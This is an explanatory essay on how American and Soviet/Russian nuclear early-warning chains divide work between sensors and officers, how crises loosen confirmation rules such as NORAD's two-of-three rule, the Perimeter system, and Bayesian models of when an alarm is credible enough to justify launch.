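# How nuclear crises alter the balance between automated warning systems and human officers

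## From sensor to launch decision: what machines do and what officers do

Nuclear early-warning systems detect missile launches and alert commanders and political leaders to a possible attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built such systems during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia operate them today. Satellites and radars pick up launches, computers process the signals, and officers in command posts judge whether the result is a real attack. The officers depend on the machines because a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour. They also have good reason to doubt the machines, because both countries' systems have produced false alarms from faulty equipment, natural signals and misread harmless launches.

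A nuclear crisis is a period in which nuclear powers threaten each other and at least one of them raises the readiness of its nuclear forces. Calm periods provide the baseline for judging whether officers treat an alarm differently in a crisis. The two periods differ partly in the kind of warning officers have. Tactical warning is evidence from satellite or radar sensors that missiles have already been launched. Strategic warning is intelligence, before any launch, that an attack is likely soon. In calm times officers have almost no strategic warning, so the evidence of an attack comes from the sensors alone.

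### The American chain

After a failed computer chip set off false alarms in June 1980, two US senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, described the American system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Details have surely changed since then, but the outline seems to have lasted. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assumed that the basic arrangement of sensors was still the same. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a similar division of labour today, in which semi-automated equipment detects and tracks possible launches and human operators interpret its output.

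Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a rocket's burning motor, and the system compares its signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. Other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. A less sensitive system might miss a real launch, so engineers accept a steady stream of detections that turn out to be harmless, and someone has to look at each one.

Radars supply the second piece of evidence. They track a solid object in flight rather than heat, so whatever causes a false alarm in an infrared detector is unlikely to cause one in a radar a few minutes later. The requirement that two physically different kinds of sensor detect the attack is called two-sensor confirmation, or "dual phenomenology" among specialists. In 1980 the PAVE PAWS radars on the American coasts would have been the first to pick up most submarine-launched missiles. The radars of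 the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Greenland, Alaska and England, would have picked up land-based missiles several minutes after that.

The results went to four command posts. The main one belonged to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America. The others were the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the coastal PAVE PAWS radars fed all four directly. All other sensors fed only NORAD, which passed its analysis on. According to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), duty officers outside NORAD therefore had some screens that showed raw reports from the satellites and those radars, and others that showed NORAD's processed picture.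 They could check the processed picture against the direct data for a submarine attack, but for land-based missiles they had no radar data of their own.

From here on people did most of the work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by the Air Force officer Richard Cammarota, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites at once while the Pentagon centre opened a conference call. Operators at the PAVE PAWS sites added their own view of how far to trust the report. There were three levels of call:

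| Conference | Who joined | What it was for | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the four command posts | Deciding whether a detection threatened North America | 1,622 in 1979, of which 78 concerned possible threats |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior people as well, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Establishing the nature of the threat and taking first steps to protect the forces | Two in 1979, two in 1980 up to the senators' report in October |
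| Missile Attack Conference | All senior personnel, including the president | Deciding on a response | Never, up to the same date |

The first conference ended with NORAD's commander judging whether the data showed a threat. If he saw a possible threat, the second conference followed. Barrett and colleagues add that NORAD also rated its confidence in the assessment as high or low, a step the senators leave out. Confidence was high when more than one radar system confirmed a satellite detection. In normal times, only a high-confidence assessment led to the third conference, where the president and the secretary of defense would hear a briefing and decide whether to launch.

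In practice, officers did not follow this sequence strictly. In Barrett and colleagues' model, a Threat Assessment Conference follows when a second sensor system corroborates the first. Yet of the four such conferences that Hart and Goldwater list, one came from simulated data that someone had mistakenly fed into NORAD's computers and another from the failed chip. No sensor had detected anything in either case. According to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, a third followed when a radar in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile. Officers evidently used Threat Assessment Conferences to settle doubts, with or without confirmation from a second sensor system.

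The confirmation rule also had a gap. Cammarota wrote that no significant action normally followed until a source other than the satellites had verified the launch, but he made an exception for "early, substantial single-source evidence". He did not say how much evidence counted as substantial.

SAC had its own procedure, which ran alongside the conferences. Without waiting for them, its duty officer could send bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft and have them start their engines. Until June 1980 his instructions were to alert this force on any indication of a missile attack. After that, under most conditions, he had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's version first. On 3 June 1980 the order to start engines went out about twelve minutes before anyone opened a conference. Hart and Goldwater thought such orders prudent because aircraft on the ground have only minutes to escape,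 and because senior civilian and military leaders must take many further steps before aircraft with running engines can be sent on a nuclear mission.

### The Soviet chain

There is no Soviet equivalent of the senators' report. The most useful account is *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, has to work largely from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, so several of the steps below are his best reading of thin evidence.

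A computer at the satellite command centre south-west of Moscow processed the satellite data, generated the alarm and graded it, for instance as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The operators could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors and form their own opinion. Above them were three further levels of assessment: the command post of the early-warning army, the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and the command centre of the General Staff.

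Some alarms apparently travelled up this chain automatically, ahead of the officers' assessments. When Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite alarm to be false in September 1983, the alarm had probably already reached the General Staff without his involvement. An officer at the bottom of the chain could tell his superiors that the computer was wrong, but he could not keep its alarm from reaching them.

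Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would set up a call between the political and military leaders. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff, and he is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. If they agreed, they would issue the preliminary command, which prepared the command system to pass on a launch order but did not launch anything itself. In peacetime the system was physically incapable of carrying out a launch order, so no launch could happen without this step. Podvig thinks the leaders might have taken it fairly readily because it was reversible.

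They would then wait for confirmation, which the General Staff expected to come from the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership could order a launch only after that, and it could also decline to. Podvig suggests that Soviet leaders might have let a single missile, or even a single explosion, go unanswered as a probable accident.

### Launching before or after impact

The two chains suggest two ways of responding to an attack. Launch on warning means launching one's own missiles before the incoming ones land, on evidence from one or two kinds of sensor. Retaliation after impact means launching only after nuclear explosions on one's own territory are confirmed. A false alarm from the sensors can cause a war under launch on warning, but it cannot do so by itself under retaliation after impact, because there will be no explosions to confirm it.

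Authors use a third term, "launch under attack", in two senses. Barrett and colleagues use it for a pre-impact launch based on evidence from two kinds of sensor, and they reserve "launch on warning" for one based on evidence from only one kind. Podvig uses "launch from under attack" for an option that the Soviet Union began to prepare in the early 1980s, in which missiles are fired after the first warheads have exploded but while others are still arriving. In the terms defined above, the first sense is launch on warning with two-sensor confirmation, and the second is a fast form of retaliation after impact.

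Published accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning. Podvig's view is that it did not, but *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited, describes launch on warning as the main option in Soviet doctrine, with the attack signal normally based on both satellite detection and radar confirmation. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) called on the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning and stop practicing it, which implies that he considered it an available option for both countries. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against Russia among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

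Podvig's answer rests mainly on geography. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, so a second kind of sensor would have confirmed an attack too late for leaders to decide on a response, and satellites did not change that. This is a strong reason for planners not to count on launch on warning, but leaders might still have chosen it, and Podvig accepts that the system technically allowed it. He thinks the recent doctrine may be a way to keep an attacker guessing. His account is better supported for the Soviet period than for present-day Russia. American practice is also unclear. Barrett and colleagues note a long debate over whether and when either country would launch on warning, and suspect that defence planners cultivate some of the uncertainty.

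### How many minutes there are

Decision time is the number of minutes between a confirmed warning and the last moment for a launch order. It is much shorter than the missile's flight because detection, confirmation and the transmission of orders all take up part of that flight. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes. They gave no figure for submarine-launched missiles but warned that the time could be short.

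Barrett and colleagues took their estimates of decision time from a 1986 study by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott. The table gives the most likely value in minutes, with the range in brackets.

| Country under apparent attack | Incoming missile | Launch on two kinds of sensor | Launch on one kind of sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land-based | 15.25 (8–22.5) | 20.25 (15–25.5) |
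| United States | Submarine-launched | 0 (0–2.5) | 3.25 (0–5.5) |
| Russia | Land-based | 11 (2–20) | 16 (9–23) |
| Russia | Submarine-launched | 0 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) |

These estimates are decades old and have wide ranges, so the comparison between the columns is more informative than the exact figures. Against land-based missiles, waiting for a second kind of sensor takes about five of the 16 or 20 minutes available, which is a tolerable delay for protection against false alarms. Against submarine-launched missiles aimed at the United States, it takes all the available time. A government that requires both two-sensor confirmation and launch before impact may be unable to have both.

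All of this applies only to a country that plans to launch before impact. Leaders who plan to retaliate after an attack must still survive it and keep their communications working, but they do not have to make an irreversible decision while the missiles are in the air.

### What the balance consists of

Four questions describe the balance between machines and officers at any point in such a chain:

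- Who raises the alarm?
- Who can reject it?
- What evidence does the next step require?
- What happens if nobody acts?

Machines raised the alarm in both countries. The power to reject it was more concentrated in the United States, where other command posts relied on NORAD's commander to judge whether it was real. In the Soviet Union, each level could add its own assessment, but the alarm was already moving up the chain of command. Steps that were harder to undo required more evidence. One unconfirmed display was enough to start bomber engines, and a validated alarm might have been enough for the Soviet preliminary command, but a launch order required far more.

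In the American system, there was no launch without an order from the leadership. The same was true in the Soviet system until the leaders issued the preliminary command. After that, a reserve command post had authority to launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. People at the reserve post would still have had to make the decision, since according to Podvig the Soviet command system never operated in the fully automatic mode that some planners had discussed.

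### Trusting the machine too much or too little

An officer with the authority to reject an alarm may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. In Podvig's account of the June 1980 alarms, officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their satellite and radar data showed no attack. Podvig doesn't use the term automation bias, but the behavior described is close to it.

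Officers can also make the opposite error and disregard a machine that is right. Soviet operators widely regarded their warning equipment as unreliable and tended to treat odd signals as malfunctions. In the mid-1970s a technical fault automatically sent the command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. One of about thirty centres obeyed, while the others recognised the order as a mistake. Podvig lists this distrust among the reasons Soviet false alarms did not become dangerous, but he does not explain how the officers recognised the mistake. They may have shown good judgement by noticing something wrong with the order, but if they simply assumed that the equipment had failed again, they might have ignored a genuine order too.

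Hart and Goldwater had the same worry about the American controllers, whom they otherwise praised. The controllers quickly recognised bad data in June 1980, but the senators were not sure the controllers could have handled a real attack that came just after stray and erroneous data.

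## How the rules for judging an alarm change when alert levels rise

A crisis can change both the rules officers use to assess an alarm and the mood in which they apply them. On the American side, the main evidence comes from Bruce Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993). Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer before he became a researcher, drew on discussions with American and Russian experts, including Russian launch officers. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the most important passages in their *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War"*.

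### NORAD's two-of-three rule

According to Blair, NORAD "in effect assigned equal weight" to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment, which normally led to a Missile Attack Conference.

In calm times, intelligence gives no sign of a coming attack, so the satellites and the radars both have to report one. In a crisis, intelligence may already supply one of the two required indications, so a false report from either the satellites or the radars is enough to supply the other. Blair drew this conclusion himself. The table applies his rule to five cases.

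| Period | Strategic intelligence | Satellites | Radars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No sign of attack | False report of a launch | Nothing | One indication: not high confidence |
| Calm | No sign of attack | Report of a launch | Report of missiles | Two indications: high confidence |
| Crisis | Attack likely | Nothing | Nothing | One indication: not high confidence |
| Crisis | Attack likely | False report of a launch | Nothing | Two indications: high confidence |
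| Crisis | Attack likely | Nothing | False report of missiles | Two indications: high confidence |

The same satellite alarm, without radar confirmation, falls short of high confidence in calm times but reaches it in a crisis. NORAD's commander may still have been able to withhold that assessment, since Blair wrote that two indications were sufficient to justify high confidence, not that they required it. After a high-confidence assessment, the president would have joined a conference, heard that NORAD was confident the attack was real, and still had to decide within a few minutes whether to launch.

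There are sensible reasons for such a rule. Waiting for the radars takes time, and against submarine-launched missiles it can take all the time available. Officers can also reasonably ask for less proof of an attack when one has become more likely. Barrett and colleagues compare strategic intelligence to a prior probability, meaning how likely officers think an attack is before the alarm arrives.

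Giving intelligence the same weight as radar is harder to defend. A radar track concerns particular objects at a particular moment, so it can show whether a satellite detection was a fault. Intelligence that an attack is likely cannot do that, and it can remain in force for weeks. In 1962 American forces spent 30 days at level 3 or 2 of DEFCON, the US scale of military readiness that runs from 5 (normal) to 1 (war). If intelligence had counted as positive throughout such a period, every false sensor report would already have had the second positive it needed. People's earlier judgement about the adversary would have replaced the check on the sensor, and a single faulty sensor would have carried more weight than in calm times.

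The quoted passages do not specify when intelligence began to count as a positive indication. The DEFCON level is a poor guide, because American forces also went to DEFCON 3 during the attacks of 11 September 2001, when there was no confrontation with Russia. Without knowing the threshold, nobody can work out from public sources how often, if ever, the looser rule applied.

### When a failed sensor counts as a warning

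According to Blair, NORAD had also begun to worry that sabotage or jamming might be causing sensor outages it could not explain. During a nuclear crisis, it therefore counted such an outage as a positive indication of attack.

The reasoning is that a country planning a surprise attack would want to blind the other side's sensors first, so officers who waited for engineers to find the fault might lose their only warning. But sensors also fail for ordinary reasons, and those failures are unexplained too until someone has had time to investigate.

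If officers treated a radar outage as hostile and also applied the two-of-three rule, they could have reached high confidence in an attack that no sensor had detected. Intelligence would have supplied one indication and the outage the other. These indications are not independent, because the crisis produces the intelligence warning and also leads officers to treat the outage as hostile, when in calm times they would treat it as a maintenance problem.

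*False Alarms, True Dangers*, which Barrett, lead author on the 2013 study, wrote for the RAND Corporation, describes an imagined case that shows how awkward this could be for the officers. A Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, and orbital debris then destroys the satellite. The operators cannot tell whether the flares were launches, fires at a gas plant or sunlight on high clouds, or whether someone sabotaged the satellite. These questions would be serious in a calm period, but in a crisis the operators would have to answer them while expecting an attack.

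Barrett and colleagues extend the outage rule to detections that officers cannot explain in time. They assume that in a crisis an unresolved Missile Display Conference would count as much as the evidence behind a Threat Assessment Conference. They estimate that officers needed one to six minutes on average to resolve a detection, most likely 3.5, which is longer than the decision time for most submarine-launched attacks. This assumption rests partly on unresolved detections and sensor outages being similar in frequency and length, and it is weaker evidence than Blair's description of what NORAD did.

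Blair's description is more than thirty years old, and Barrett and colleagues cite only Blair for the two-of-three rule and for NORAD's treatment of outages. The words "in effect" suggest that he was summarising NORAD's practice, and there may have been no written formula. The rule for calm times is also uncertain, because a different author says that more than one radar system had to confirm a warning, which is stricter than any two of three. On either version, though, a crisis reduced the number of sensors that had to agree. Cammarota's exception for single-source evidence gives Blair some support, although Cammarota tied it to the strength of the evidence and did not mention a crisis.

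### Combat mode and the preliminary command

The Soviet Union and Russia also planned to change their procedures in a crisis, but the changes mostly concerned preparations for launch. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, planners assumed that a serious crisis would come before almost any use of nuclear weapons, giving both sides time to go on high alert. Commanders could then disperse mobile missiles, send submarines out of port and load nuclear weapons onto bombers. The national leader, as supreme commander, would go to a command centre and formally take charge of the armed forces. The command system would probably switch at the same time from regular combat duty to combat mode, in which he could use it to order a strike.

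In a surprise attack, the satellite alarm gives warning, activates the emergency link for the leaders' conference call, and helps bring the command system into combat mode. If a crisis has already led to the switch to combat mode, the chapter suggests that the satellite signal "may not play such a significant role".

Barrett and colleagues infer from this that satellites might play a smaller part in confirming an attack. That goes further than the chapter, which discusses what an alarm triggers and leaves open whether officers in a crisis would need less evidence before believing it.

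Barrett and colleagues also point out that Russian officers could issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. This was an exception to two-sensor confirmation. The satellites could not see every place from which a missile might come, so officers needed a way to declare an attack that only the radars had detected. The chapter does not limit this exception to crises, and radar-only alarms probably had to meet stricter criteria and might have taken longer to confirm.

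In calm times the preliminary command would follow a validated alarm, but once the forces were on high alert, the supreme commander could issue it without any alarm, based on his own view of the situation. Podvig adds that in a crisis the General Staff could probably raise the forces' readiness even before this command.

In calm times, a false alarm would start the preparations for a possible launch. In a crisis, those preparations might be complete, and the reserve command post might already hold its conditional authority to launch. A false alarm could then remove the last technical barrier to a launch order because, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader could not send one without the "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the minister of defence would have had to order the central command post to generate the signal by hand.

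The danger would depend on what the leaders did next. If Podvig is right that they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, a false alarm would still not have led to a launch. But if they were prepared to launch on warning, the early preliminary command would have given them one fewer chance to reconsider.

Russia also had a policy loosely resembling the American rule on outages. It warned in its 1993 military doctrine that deliberate actions threatening the early-warning system could make a conventional war more likely to turn nuclear. In the chapter's interpretation, this allowed Russia to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system. Barrett and colleagues call the arrangement "somewhat analogous" to NORAD's, but a deliberate attack differs from an unexplained failure. Officers might confuse the two in a crisis, but Barrett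 and colleagues cite no Russian rule requiring them to presume the worst.

The evidence for all of this is thin. According to the chapter, there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system, and most of the chapter's account comes from another book by Blair, published in 1995. The American and Russian descriptions are therefore less independent than they look. Practical experience adds little evidence, because the Soviet Union seldom put its nuclear forces on high alert and did so only on a limited scale.

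### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", is a Soviet system for sending a launch order after an attack has destroyed normal communications. Its command rockets fly over the missile fields and broadcast the order and the launch codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their local crews. In his Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) writes that Perimeter entered service in 1985. He relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system.

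Perimeter belongs to the crisis procedures because it is normally off. In Thompson's account it works as follows:

1. A high official switches it on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff. If it does, and no further signs of attack follow for a period of perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
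4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

The person in the bunker then decides whether to launch the command rockets. He might be a minister who moved there when the crisis began, or a junior officer recently out of the academy. Barrett describes much the same process and notes that this person would know little beyond what the system reported about explosions and lost communications.

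Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter is. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the designers originally planned for the command rockets to launch by themselves if leaders had activated the system and then sent no order to stop within a set time. The planners later rejected this because they might not have been able to stop the process once it began. The idea still had some support in 1985. Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) reproduces part of a Central Committee document from that year in which Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department for military industry, complained that a proposal for fully automated retaliation had not received enough attention. Under that proposal, leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary they had done so.

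A senior official would hardly have complained in these terms about a system that already existed, so the document supports Podvig's view that the system never worked fully automatically, at least up to 1985. Thompson's article is less consistent. It says the system was meant to guarantee an automatic response, but also quotes Yarynich insisting that the people in the bunker "can" launch, which leaves the choice to them. Barrett reports that Western analysts disagree about how much of the system the Soviet Union ever deployed.

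Some of the confusion probably comes from the missiles in silos, which can launch without their crews, but only after the decision in the bunker has been made and the command rockets have sent the signal. The better-supported view is that a person makes that decision, but nobody outside Russia seems to know how much discretion that person has. Podvig himself describes the autonomy of the reserve command post as unknown.

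### Does Perimeter make leaders more patient?

Those who knew Perimeter from the inside defend it as a restraint on their own leaders. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was to "cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who fears losing his missiles has a reason to launch on an ambiguous alarm. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate even after his death, he can switch it on and wait to see whether anything explodes. Explosions on home territory are much easier to confirm than distant launches. According to Thompson, being able to wait was valuable from December 1983, when the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany and Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact.

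The argument makes sense, and Barrett notes that some Western analysts have also thought Perimeter less dangerous than launch on warning. But the argument holds only if leaders trust the system. The testimony for it comes from former Soviet insiders speaking long afterwards, one of whom had helped build Perimeter. Thompson gives no example of a leader who held back because of the system. There may be no such example, since the Soviet alerts that Barrett and colleagues list all took place before 1985.

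The main objection is that Perimeter replaces one kind of false alarm with another, because its sensors might mistake a meteorite for a nuclear explosion. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. In 1990 American satellites registered such an explosion over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Department of Defense took months to establish what it was. To cause a false alarm in Perimeter, however, a meteorite would have to explode in the wrong place, while the system was on, at about the time that communications failed, which is very unlikely.

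Barrett is rightly more worried about a real nuclear explosion from another source. In one of his scenarios, terrorists detonate a weapon near Moscow two days after Russia has gone on alert. The blast sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. A single event has then satisfied both conditions, even though they appear to be separate confirmations. The official in the bunker has felt the explosion but cannot learn who caused it. An attack by a third country could produce the same indications.

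The officer in the bunker would also be badly placed to overrule the system, because he could not consult other sensors or call another command post as officers elsewhere in the chain can. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that a soldier alone in a bunker, with a checklist and every sign that his country had been destroyed, would launch. Yarynich replied that he could not say what he would do. His answer is hardly reassuring, but it is some evidence that the human decision is not a formality.

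Perimeter may well lower the risk that leaders launch on a false alarm from satellites or radars. It does this by leaving part of the decision in a crisis to someone who has far less information than those leaders.

### What is public about current rules

Russia published a revised nuclear doctrine in November 2024. The new version keeps the 2020 condition about missile launches and adds reliable data on a "massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", a broader category than ballistic missiles. Podvig reads this as clearly allowing for launch on warning, although he expects the command system's basic operation to be much as it was in Soviet times. The passages he quotes do not define reliable data or specify whether the standard changes in a crisis.

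The state of Russia's satellites may matter more than the wording. In December 2025, Podvig reported in his newsletter, *Russian Nuclear Forces*, that only one Russian early-warning satellite appeared to be working. With so little coverage, Russian officers must depend heavily on radar in both calm and crisis, and they are less able to confirm that the United States has launched nothing. Yarynich said in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place and that Russia kept upgrading it, but that information is now seventeen years old.

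The United States has said more about who decides than about what evidence is needed. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Pranay Vaddi discusses the US commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. NORAD's Cold War procedure, including the two-of-three rule, would probably have met this standard because officers ran every conference and the president had the final decision. The commitment therefore doesn't settle whether strategic intelligence can still take the place of a sensor.

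Less is public about China. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi issued parallel statements that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi says he would not call this an agreement, and his fellow guest Chris McGuire, who also worked on nuclear policy in the US government, says Chinese officials are rarely willing to discuss the subject. The statements do not address how Chinese officers would assess a warning before their leaders had to decide whether to use the weapons.

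## What probability models say about alarms in a crisis

An officer who thinks an attack has become more likely has some reason to believe an alarm that he would dismiss on a quiet day. Given numerical estimates, probability theory can show how much more believable the alarm should be. It can also show why a leader who takes an alarm seriously may still do better to wait. A few researchers have used the same mathematics to estimate how often false alarms would start a war, but they had to guess some of the most important inputs.

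### Bayes' rule for an alarm

An alarm can arise in two ways: the sensor detects a real attack, or it reports one when there is none. Bayes' rule compares how often each happens. Let p be the prior probability of an attack in a given hour, d the chance that the sensor detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack. The chance of a true alarm in that hour is p × d, and the chance of a false one is (1 − p) × f. The probability that an alarm is real is the share of true alarms among all alarms:

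P(attack, given an alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

As an illustration, suppose a warning system detects 95% of real attacks and produces two serious false alarms a year (about 0.00023 an hour), as NORAD's did in each year from 1978 to 1980. Suppose also that the prior probability of an attack is one in 100 million per hour in calm times and one in 10,000 per hour in a crisis. The calm rate amounts to about one attack in 11,000 years, and the crisis rate to a 7% chance of attack over 30 days.

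A million hours of crisis would then bring 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 95, and about 228 false alarms. An alarm in a crisis would therefore have a 29% chance of being real (95 of 323). With equally good equipment, a hundred million hours of calm would bring one attack and about 22,800 false alarms, so an alarm in calm times would have a 0.004% chance of being real.

Officers are therefore justified in taking the same alarm more seriously in a crisis. How much more seriously depends on the prior probability of an attack, which no instrument measures. Two competent officers looking at the same screen could disagree widely, because the alarm has a 4% chance of being real if the crisis prior is one in 100,000 per hour and an 81% chance if it is one in 1,000.

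Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, has worked on such problems since the 1980s. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief and addresses what decision makers should do when they have so little evidence that the probabilities are "fuzzy". Suppose the officers in the example cannot tell whether the calm or the crisis prior is right and think each equally likely. Their average prior is about one in 20,000, which gives the alarm a 17% chance of being real. The crisis prior is so much higher that it largely determines the average, so officers who only half believe in the crisis should still treat an alarm very differently from officers who are sure there is no crisis.

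### What a second sensor adds

Suppose a second kind of sensor also detects 95% of real attacks, but confirms only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms. It is 95 times as likely to confirm a real attack as a false alarm, so its confirmation multiplies the odds of an attack by 95. The table shows the result, along with some less favourable cases.

| Evidence | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an attack | 0.004% | 29% |
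| A second, independent sensor agrees | 0.4% | 97.5% |
| The second sensor sees nothing when it should have seen the missiles | 0.0002% | 2% |
| One sensor reports an attack, but false alarms are twice as frequent | 0.002% | 17% |
| Both sensors agree, but one false alarm in ten comes from a fault they share | 0.04% | 78% |
| Both sensors agree, but half of all false alarms come from a shared fault | 0.008% | 44% |

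In this example, an alarm from one sensor in a crisis is more likely to be real than an alarm from two sensors in calm times. This supports NORAD's two-of-three rule, which let strategic intelligence stand in for a sensor. Giving intelligence the same weight as the second sensor amounts to assuming that a crisis multiplies the odds of an attack by about 95, and the example assumes a much larger increase. The rule's weakness is that it allowed NORAD to report "high confidence" in both situations, although the probability of an attack in the example is 0.4% in calm times and 29% in a crisis, both too low for that description.

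The rule also counted only positive indications. If the satellites report a launch but the radars detect nothing after the missiles should have come into view, the probability in the crisis column falls from 29% to 2%. An officer who stops at two positive indications out of three ignores that evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) describes a case in which the absence of signals pointed towards an attack. In the weeks before Pearl Harbor, the Japanese fleet had stopped using its radios, and American analysts misread what that meant. The absence of a signal is informative only when the officer knows what signal to expect, and it is very little evidence if the radar has broken down or has not yet had time to detect anything.

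A crisis may also make the sensors less reliable. More military activity creates more events that could be mistaken for an attack, and operators may report things they would otherwise ignore. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, attributed a rise in NORAD's conferences partly to Soviet missile tests, more sensitive equipment and new criteria for calling a conference. These causes are not specific to a crisis, but they show that the number of alarms depends on activity and procedure as well as on faults. If a crisis doubled the false-alarm rate, one alarm would have a 17% chance of being real rather than 29%. Officers should discount an alarm somewhat for the extra activity, but in this example the higher prior probability of an attack matters far more.

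Shared faults are a bigger problem because they can trigger false alarms in both sensors at once. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that affects both systems, such as a computer that processes data from both, agreement between them raises the probability of an attack to 78% instead of 97.5%. If half of false alarms do, it reaches only 44%. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018), a set of notes on nuclear command and control, summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter: redundant sensors are very unlikely to err at the same time, but with a common failure mode the system "may defeat itself".

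### When an alarm justifies a launch

A leader needs to know more than how likely the attack is, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let q be the probability that the alarm is real. If the attack is real and the leader waits, the country loses some of its ability to retaliate. Call that loss W. If the alarm is false and the leader launches, he has started a nuclear war by mistake. Call that cost M. The expected cost of waiting is q × W, and the expected cost of launching is (1 − q) × M. Launching has the lower expected cost only when:

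q > M / (M + W)

W, the loss from waiting, covers only what an early launch would save. It leaves out the destruction that the incoming missiles cause, because they will land whatever the leader does. If a mistaken launch is as bad as the loss from waiting, the threshold is 50%. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91%, and if it is 100 times as bad, 99%.

In the example, with a 29% chance that the attack is real, a leader should launch only if waiting would do more than twice as much harm as starting a nuclear war by mistake, and it is hard to see why it would. Even at 97.5%, launching is right only if starting a war by mistake would do less than about 40 times as much harm as waiting. An alarm can be credible enough to send crews to their aircraft without being nearly credible enough for a launch.

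Survivable forces raise the threshold by reducing W. If submarines at sea can retaliate next week as well as they can now, launching early saves little, and the leader should demand near certainty before launching. If W is zero, an alarm does not justify a launch unless the attack is certain.

People disagree about how large W is. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System* recounts an argument against waiting, which is that an attack might paralyse the command system and that retaliation afterwards would in any case be much less effective. On this view, surviving missiles may be of little use without anyone to order their launch. *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* records the opposite conclusion for the United States, that enough of the command system would survive to ensure massive retaliation, even if it came late. This second view makes W small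 if the purpose is to deter an attack, but leaves it larger if the purpose is to destroy particular targets before the enemy can use them.

The idea of a critical probability dates from the early years of nuclear missiles. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, written at RAND, compared striking with waiting in a similar way. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, added equipment reliability to the comparison. They considered four policies, from launch on warning to launch only after impact. For each, they proposed a way to calculate the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that the country would be unable to respond because the warning system had failed or the attack had destroyed part of its forces. A policy that reduces one of these risks tends to increase the other. They called their own treatment of surviving forces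 "very crude", a serious limitation because W depends on it.

A crisis can move the threshold in either direction. A leader who thinks war is coming anyway will see less harm in starting it by mistake, so M and the threshold both fall. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) makes a related distinction between a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons and its threshold for using them, and notes that both change with circumstances. But the usual crisis preparations, such as sending submarines to sea, make the forces harder to destroy, so W falls and the threshold rises. The leader then has more reason to believe an alarm but less need to act on it quickly.

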